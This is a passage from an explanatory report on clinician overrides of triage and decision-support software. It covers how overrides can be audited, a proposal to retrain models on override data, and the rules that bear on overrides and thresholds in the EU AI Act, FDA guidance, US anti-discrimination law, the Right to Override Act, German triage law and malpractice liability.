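- rely, where the clinician generally followed it;
- consider, where the clinician weighed the recommendation and then accepted or rejected it;
- negotiate, where the clinician followed part of it and rejected or delayed the rest.

Two clinicians can therefore leave the same record for opposite reasons. A clinician who ignores the recommendation but makes the same decision independently looks like one who accepted it. Until the software makes a mistake, a clinician who simply relies on it also looks the same as one who accepts its recommendation after careful thought.

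Negotiation is easy to miss in triage because an urgency level is a single number. A nurse might leave a patient at the recommended level 3 but arrange an immediate heart tracing and ask a colleague to check the patient every ten minutes. The software would record agreement, even though the nurse acted on a higher estimate of the risk. Audits of overrides should examine what staff did as well as the level they entered. The study had few participants and no live patients, so it can't show how common each pattern is on a real ward.

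### Judging an override record fairly

Override rates vary widely. Singh and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. A high rate may mean that the threshold is too low or that clinicians are dismissing good advice. A low rate may mean that the software is accurate or that staff accept whatever it recommends.

An alert that nobody looked at shouldn't count as an override. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. The other 87% show that staff had stopped reading the alerts, but not whether they would have judged them correctly.

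Telling a bad threshold from bad overrides requires knowing what happened to the patients. Suppose software recommends level 2 for 1,000 patients whose risk it puts above a 6% threshold, and nurses lower 600 of them to level 3. If 12 of the 600 (2%) had an emergency, the nurses were right as a group and the score overestimated their risk. If 54 (9%) did, the nurses were wrong on average, but they could still have been right about 300 of the patients if those 300 had a 1% risk and the rest had a 17% risk.

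Overrides are hard to judge because nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice. If a nurse raises a patient to level 2 and this prevents a collapse, the override looks unnecessary. If a nurse lowers a patient to level 3 and the patient dies, the override seems to have caused the death, even if nothing could have saved the patient. Auditors who count bad outcomes will therefore tend to undervalue overrides that raise urgency and to blame nurses for some deaths they couldn't have prevented.

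A department can reduce this problem by checking whether the patient already had the emergency on arrival, because the urgency level can't change that. It then needs to follow up patients who went home without tests, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did, because its records otherwise won't distinguish a missed heart attack from no heart attack.

Reviewers can also judge the decision itself. They should see only what the nurse knew at the time, without the outcome, because people who know that a patient died tend to find warning signs obvious. This is slow, so a hospital could review a random sample of overrides. The sample should also include some accepted recommendations, because automation bias would appear there.

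Hospitals should be careful about ranking individual nurses by their overrides. If a nurse lowers the triage priority of 40 patients a year and 5% of such patients have an emergency, the number of emergencies the nurse misses will vary between zero and four in most years by chance alone, so a nurse who missed four could easily be as good as one who missed none.

The strongest evidence would come from randomizing which nurses see the software's recommendation for patients close to the threshold. This would show whether nurses do better with advice they can override than with no advice. To learn whether the overrides themselves help, a hospital would have to compare recommendations that staff can override with ones they can't. That comparison would be ethical only where the possible harm is small and a doctor can still step in.

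### Training models on overrides

*Learning from Disagreement* proposes treating overrides as training data. Companies already improve chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer and training the model towards the preferred one. Singh and colleagues argue that a clinician who rejects a recommendation and does something else expresses the same kind of preference, but with more expertise and a result that others can later observe.

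One proposal is to sort clinician overrides into five types, each of which should lead to a different change, rather than have the model learn from every override in the same way. The triage examples here are invented.

| Type of override | Triage example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient takes warfarin, which the score ignores | The model's inputs |
| Judgement | An experienced nurse thinks the score gives a fast pulse too much weight | The recommendation |
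| Workflow | The nurse agrees with level 2 but has no bed free | Nothing in the model |
| Protocol | A hospital rule sends all pregnant patients elsewhere | The model's record of local rules |
| Capability | A new nurse isn't confident assessing small children | Training and support for the nurse |

The proposal's main idea is to give more weight to clinicians who are skilled at the decision in question. In its formula, the chance that a clinician prefers their own action to the recommendation is

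σ(β × (value of own action − value of recommendation)),

where σ is a standard curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β rises with the clinician's skill. If the clinician's action is better by 1 unit, someone with a β of 2 prefers it 88% of the time, while someone with a β of 0.5 does so only 62% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. The skilled clinician's choice therefore reveals more about which action is better.

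Singh and colleagues warn that without this weighting, a model can learn to stop making good recommendations that many clinicians find difficult, which they call suppression bias. In their example, 35 of 50 clinicians decline to start a heart failure drug because they lack experience with it, and the model learns to rate the drug as a bad choice. The weighting prevents this only if each of the 15 acceptances counts for more than 2.3 times as much as each override. The paper doesn't set the weights, so the framework doesn't guarantee the right result.

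Skill is even harder to measure, because the method estimates it partly from how well the current model predicts a clinician's choices. A nurse who often disagrees with the model because they notice things it misses could therefore look unskilled, and the model would learn least from the choices most useful for correcting it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and propose checking the trained model against patients' outcomes. But that check requires estimating what would have happened under the other choice, which is the same problem that makes overrides hard to audit.

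The proposal also suits triage less well than chronic care, for which Singh and colleagues, all affiliated with a company called Altitude, developed it. In chronic care, one clinician makes many similar decisions about the same patients over months. Singh and colleagues say that acute care provides much sparser data. A triage nurse usually sees a patient once, for a few minutes, and may never learn what happened to them. The paper reports no test of the framework, although validation is under way.

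For now, a triage department would do better to use the five types in its audits than to let software retrain itself on overrides. A committee that found 40 overrides involving warfarin could add warfarin to the score and test the new score before using it. If the committee found that most overrides happened when beds were full, it would know that moving the threshold was unlikely to help.

Automatic learning carries a further risk, which Singh and colleagues call the no-self-correction problem. Suppose nurses routinely lower the urgency of young women with chest pain, and the software learns to recommend level 3 for them. The nurses then have nothing to override, so the override rate falls and the system seems to have improved. The few women who are having heart attacks wait longer, and no record shows that the software would once have put them in level 2. A hospital that retrains on overrides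 should keep running the old version in the background and review the patients it ranks as more urgent than the new version does.

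## What the law requires of thresholds and overrides

The major laws on triage software regulate the software that applies a threshold and the clinician's freedom to depart from it, but none sets the score at which staff must act. Some of these laws don't apply yet, and one of the most relevant measures is still a bill.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists by use in Annex III. Point 5(d), reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", along with software that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending ambulances.

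The European Commission's draft guidelines interpret this broadly. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, they classify software that prioritizes emergency department patients as high-risk even if it makes no formal clinical assessment. A chatbot that assesses urgency in a mental health crisis could also be covered, but appointment software is not. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* quotes more cautious wording, that triage systems "may qualify". The Act exempts some software that does only narrow tasks, but not if it profiles individuals, and a program that estimates one patient's risk almost certainly does.

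The EU AI Act applies only to AI, and its recitals exclude programs that just carry out rules written by people. The Act therefore probably does not cover software that adds up a NEWS2 score and raises an alert at 5. It does cover a machine-learning model with a fixed cut-off, although nurses may be unable to change the threshold in either system.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can stay alert to automation bias and can disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. Under Article 26, the hospital must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job.

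The power to override therefore belongs to whoever the hospital appoints, who need not be the clinician treating the patient. If a hospital appoints a senior doctor, its software could stop a triage nurse from lowering an urgency level, as long as the doctor could lower it. Article 14 seems to rule out a hard stop that nobody can lift, but not one that a second person can lift. A regulator could object if the doctor took an hour to respond in an emergency, because the Act requires oversight to match the system's risks and setting.

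### Which EU date applies to triage software

Article 14 doesn't yet bind triage software. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates, largely because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

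Much triage software belongs to both groups. Under EU device law, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs an independent body's approval. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that needing this approval automatically makes an AI device high-risk. The rule may not cover some devices that makers can certify themselves, but a triage program among them would still fall under Annex III.

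The most natural reading is that the December 2027 date applies to emergency triage software whether or not it is also a medical device, because Annex III covers it either way. A maker might argue that the later date, written for regulated products, should take priority. If that argument is wrong, a hospital that accepted it could spend eight months using noncompliant software.

Industry groups had wanted device law alone to cover medical AI. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* reports that makers will instead face parallel requirements under device law and the AI Act, although the Omnibus lets the Commission limit AI Act duties where product law already gives equal protection. The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a "safety component" to exclude software meant only to improve efficiency. A triage program sold only to shorten queues would still fall under Annex III, which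 covers triage whether or not the software is a safety component.

Under Article 111, most systems already on the market when the duties start become subject to them only after a significant change in design. It isn't clear whether moving a threshold would count. If it did, makers would have a reason not to fix a badly calibrated threshold.

### How the FDA separates advice from devices

In the United States, much depends on whether triage software is a medical device, because makers generally need authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell one that carries significant risk. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support from the definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria that software must meet to qualify:

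- it doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment;
- it works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines;
- it gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgement;
- it lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

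The FDA published this guidance on January 6, 2026, reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction, and still listed it as final in September. The guidance isn't legally binding, but the FDA uses it to tell makers how the agency intends to apply the law.

Most triage alerts fail the fourth criterion. The FDA doesn't accept that software for urgent decisions can meet it, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning and will be more prone to automation bias. The agency's 2022 guidance treated urgency as a problem under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the overall approach to urgent decisions hasn't changed, and that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

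The revision does more for risk scores. Software that gives one score or one recommendation fails the third criterion, because the FDA expects it to offer options. The agency now says it won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that this doesn't make every score acceptable. The FDA's examples show where the line falls:

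| Software | FDA's treatment |
|---|---|
| Alerts staff to possible sepsis or stroke | Device |
| Alerts staff to deterioration, using hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings | Device |
| Advises whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre | Device |
| Predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours | Device |
| Predicts the risk of such events with no urgent time frame | Device rules not enforced |
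| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Device rules not enforced |
| Recommends a particular antibiotic from symptoms and history | Device rules not enforced |
| Warns of an interaction between two drugs | Not a device, if the clinician can review the basis |

The FDA treats hourly vital signs as a pattern, but usually not those taken at separate visits. A program that calculated NEWS2 once in a clinic might therefore meet the first criterion, while one that recalculated it every hour on a ward probably wouldn't.

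At a public meeting recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that neither use in acute care nor predicting harm within 24 hours makes software a device by itself. The test is whether the clinician has time to consider the basis for the recommendation. This is sensible, but makers will find it hard to apply without a definition of "time-critical". A maker that wanted to avoid regulation could also describe the same model as predicting risk over three days instead of one.

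The FDA's approach favours software that clinicians can realistically disagree with, but it gives them no right to override. A hard stop would fail the third criterion because it would direct the clinician's judgement. The software would then fall under device rules, but it would not be banned. The guidance also does not set a threshold or a ratio of missed cases to false alarms.

Software that advises patients, such as a chatbot that tells people whether to go to the emergency department, can't use the exclusion because the third criterion requires the user to be a health professional. Under other policies, the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some patient software, so failing the criterion doesn't determine how the agency would treat a particular chatbot.

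### The duty not to discriminate

A hospital can break the law by using a threshold that discriminates, even if the FDA has cleared the software. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and a 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term includes written protocols and paper charts as well as software.

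The regulation forbids hospitals from discriminating through such tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. It also requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination. Hospitals had until May 1, 2025, to comply with this second requirement.

TriageGO uses age and sex, so a hospital would have to identify it and consider the risk of discrimination. The hospital wouldn't have to remove age, which can be a legitimate predictor of illness. SOFA, the organ-failure score in many ventilator protocols, has no input for race, so the duty to search wouldn't cover it on that ground. The general ban still applies to SOFA, whose use of creatinine appears to disadvantage Black patients, but a hospital that searched only for inputs such as race or age would miss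 the problem.

The man who can't speak and loses ventilator priority because of SOFA's consciousness scale might have a stronger claim, because he could argue that the speech component measures a disability in his case. The regulation doesn't expressly require an override, but allowing a clinician to correct his score would be one reasonable way to reduce the risk.

### The Right to Override Act

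A bill before Congress, the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997), would go further and protect a clinician's decision to override. Senator Ed Markey introduced it in the US Senate on October 9, 2025. It defines decision support widely enough to include software based on clinical guidelines, so it would cover a computerized NEWS2 as well as machine-learning tools.

Employers that use such software would have to let health professionals override it promptly when the professionals judge that this is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law, including civil rights law. They would also have to train staff on the software's limits and when to override it. A committee with at least as many non-managers as managers would meet every quarter to review the policies.

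An employer could not punish a professional for an override that complied with these rules. The bill defines punishment to include a poor performance review or a worse schedule, as well as dismissal. The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for repeat violations. Professionals could also sue, and courts could award up to three times their actual losses.

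The bill might make some current restrictions illegal. Hospitals that let nurses move a patient only one level from TriageGO's recommendation would probably have to allow larger changes, such as from level 4 to level 2. A stop that required a pharmacist's approval might be legal if approval came quickly, since the bill requires "timely" overrides, but it could still be challenged because the decision belongs to the professional.

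The bill fits rationing less well because its only test is whether an override is appropriate for "the patient". If software ranked two patients for one ventilator, each patient's doctor could claim a right to override the ranking. The triage officer is also a health professional with a right to independent judgement, and the bill doesn't settle whose decision would prevail.

### Limits on sharing override data

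Under the bill, an employer's policy would have to prohibit sharing data that shows how often a particular professional follows or overrides the software. The ban would also cover data about groups small enough for someone to infer who was in them. The bill makes exceptions for explaining a decision to a patient and for legal proceedings about malpractice, negligence or other violations of law.

This would protect nurses from managers who rank them by how often they agree with the software, but the bill has no exception for quality improvement. It allows employers to review how well the software performs, so a hospital could probably still count overrides across a large department. Sending one nurse's overrides to a reviewer, or giving more weight to skilled clinicians when training a model, would be harder. The bill doesn't define "sharing", so it is unclear whether a hospital's own audit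 team could see the names.

### Support, objections and status

Supporters argue that clinicians are responsible for patients and need the power to act on what they know. Mary Turner, president of National Nurses United, says in a statement published by Capitol Releases that nurses' expertise "cannot and should not be automated". MeriTalk reports that Markey told a Senate hearing about nurses who can't override clinical software without someone else's permission. Colleagues can also apply pressure, as they did to the nurse in Nevada.

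The main objections concern cost and litigation. congress.wiki's bill summary, *Right to Override Act*, warns that fines and lawsuits might raise employers' insurance costs and discourage them from adopting AI. The large fines are for retaliation, which a hospital can avoid. But every hospital would have to pay for training and quarterly committees, which would burden a small clinic with one simple alert more than a large health system.

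The restriction on discipline creates a more difficult problem. Among nurses using TriageGO, those who rarely agreed with the software did worse than it would have done alone. If such a nurse sincerely believed each override was right for the patient, an employer might be unable to mention the overrides in a performance review. The employer could still act on poor care, but the nurse could claim the overrides were the real reason. An exception for confidential professional review would solve much of this problem without letting managers punish disagreement.

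Slower adoption would harm patients only if the software helped them. Delaying Kaiser Permanente's alert might have led to more deaths, while delaying the first Epic sepsis model might have done little harm at some hospitals. The survey of nurses in Shanghai tentatively suggests that override rights might even make staff more willing to use software.

The bill is not law. The Senate referred it to its health committee on the day Markey introduced it, and PolicySoup's *Right to Override Act* still showed it there in June 2026. LegiScan's *US SB2997* listed no later action at the end of August. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, a senator would have to introduce it again.

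### Germany's triage statute

Germany's statute governed the doctors' triage decision itself. In December 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the legislature had breached its duty to protect disabled people from discrimination if intensive care ran short. Parliament responded a year later by adding section 5c to the Infection Protection Act.

The section applied when a communicable disease left too few intensive care places. It allowed doctors to choose between patients only by their current, short-term chance of survival. They could consider another illness only if it substantially reduced that chance, and they couldn't use age, disability or frailty as criteria. Unlike New York's protocol, the section didn't let them take a place from one patient to give it to another. Two experienced specialists had to assess the patients independently and agree. If they disagreed, a third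 joined them.

The statute contained no numerical threshold. Software could have estimated each patient's short-term survival, but the two specialists would still have had to make the decision. They could have disagreed with the software's estimate, but they could not have replaced the legal criterion with another, such as how many years a patient might live.

Emergency and intensive care doctors complained to the court that the rules violated their freedom of conscience and their occupational freedom. The court declared the rules void in an order of September 23, 2025 (1 BvR 2284/23 and 1 BvR 2285/23). It held that occupational freedom, protected by Article 12(1) of the Basic Law, includes doctors' freedom from outside instructions about whether and how to treat a patient. The rules restricted that freedom, so they needed a valid legal basis.

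Germany's federal parliament lacked the power to make the triage rules. The constitution lets it legislate on measures against dangerous or communicable diseases. The court held that this covers measures to prevent or fight a disease, but not rules for dealing with a pandemic's consequences, such as a shortage of intensive care places. The states have the power to make those rules.

The court therefore did not reject short-term survival as a criterion, or rule that doctors must be free to choose any criterion they like. A state could pass similar rules, but it would have to justify the restriction on doctors and still protect disabled patients. Until the states act, the ruling leaves a gap in the protection that the court called for in 2021. State laws could also differ, so a patient's chance of treatment might depend on which state the hospital is in.

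### Following a wrong threshold or overriding a right one

A clinician's liability rarely depends on the threshold alone. In an American malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the clinician gave less than reasonable care and that this caused harm. A low score doesn't excuse a doctor who ignored obvious signs of a stroke. Doctors can also override a high score without being negligent if they have good evidence that it is wrong.

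Suppose software recommends triage level 4 for a man who takes warfarin and has a cut on his head. If the nurse knows about the warfarin but accepts level 4, following the software is a weak defence, because a careful nurse would have chosen a more urgent level. If the nurse had no way of knowing about the drug and the software didn't account for it, the hospital or the software's maker may bear more of the blame. If a hard stop prevented the nurse from changing the level, the case against the nurse would be weaker still, provided the nurse had asked for help.

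Experiments with mock jurors suggest that overriding correct advice is legally riskier than following it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's recommendation and the patient was harmed. When the system had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not improve their judgement of the doctor in the same way.

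Bernstein and colleagues (2025) studied missed diagnoses in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed. About 73% of mock jurors sided with the patient if an AI system had detected the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had also missed it. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%.

Telling jurors how often the system's positive findings were wrong lowered the 73% to about 49% in the brain-bleed case but made little difference in the cancer case. Error rates could matter in the same way in a triage case. A nurse who dismissed a correct alert would look less careless to a jury that knew seven in ten of the system's alerts were false.

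These participants answered individually, without hearing opposing lawyers or deliberating, so real verdicts might differ. Neither experiment involved a triage nurse with a queue of patients. Still, the results suggest that a clinician worried about being sued has more reason to accept a high score than to dismiss it, which could lead to over-triage even when the software allows overrides freely.

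### Override logs in court

A log can show what the software recommended, when the clinician responded and what reason they gave. A specific reason written at the time, such as "stopped warfarin two years ago, confirmed with pharmacy", is good evidence of careful judgement. If the clinician chose "Will Monitor as Recommended" from a menu and the record shows no monitoring, the log helps the patient's case.

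Logs can also be evidence against a hospital. If nurses recorded the same missing fact in 40 overrides and nobody corrected the score, a patient harmed by the 41st error could argue that the hospital knew about the problem. Hospitals still shouldn't keep fewer records, because that would make the error harder to find and leave less evidence to defend a justified override.

These records could still be used in court under the Right to Override Act, which limits data sharing but makes an exception for malpractice cases. The Act also states that clinicians remain liable for negligent care they provide by overriding. A nurse could therefore be protected from dismissal for an override but still lose a lawsuit over it. This division is reasonable because an employer's power to punish disagreement is a different problem from a patient's claim for compensation. However, the risk of a lawsuit could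 encourage clinicians to record vague reasons for overriding or accept recommendations they doubt.

A right to override can also shift blame onto the clinician, because a hospital or software company can say that the clinician should have rejected the bad advice. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the state's AB 2575 bill would stop AI developers and organizations that use AI from using a clinician's failure to override as a defense. This would give them more reason to correct a bad threshold instead of relying on staff to catch its errors.

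A new EU product liability directive, which treats software as a product, will give patients another way to seek compensation. If triage software put on the market after December 9, 2026 is defective and harms a patient, the patient will be able to claim against its maker without proving negligence, but will still have to prove the defect and that it caused the harm. That may be difficult if a nurse saw the recommendation and made the final decision, because the maker can argue that the nurse's judgement caused the harm.
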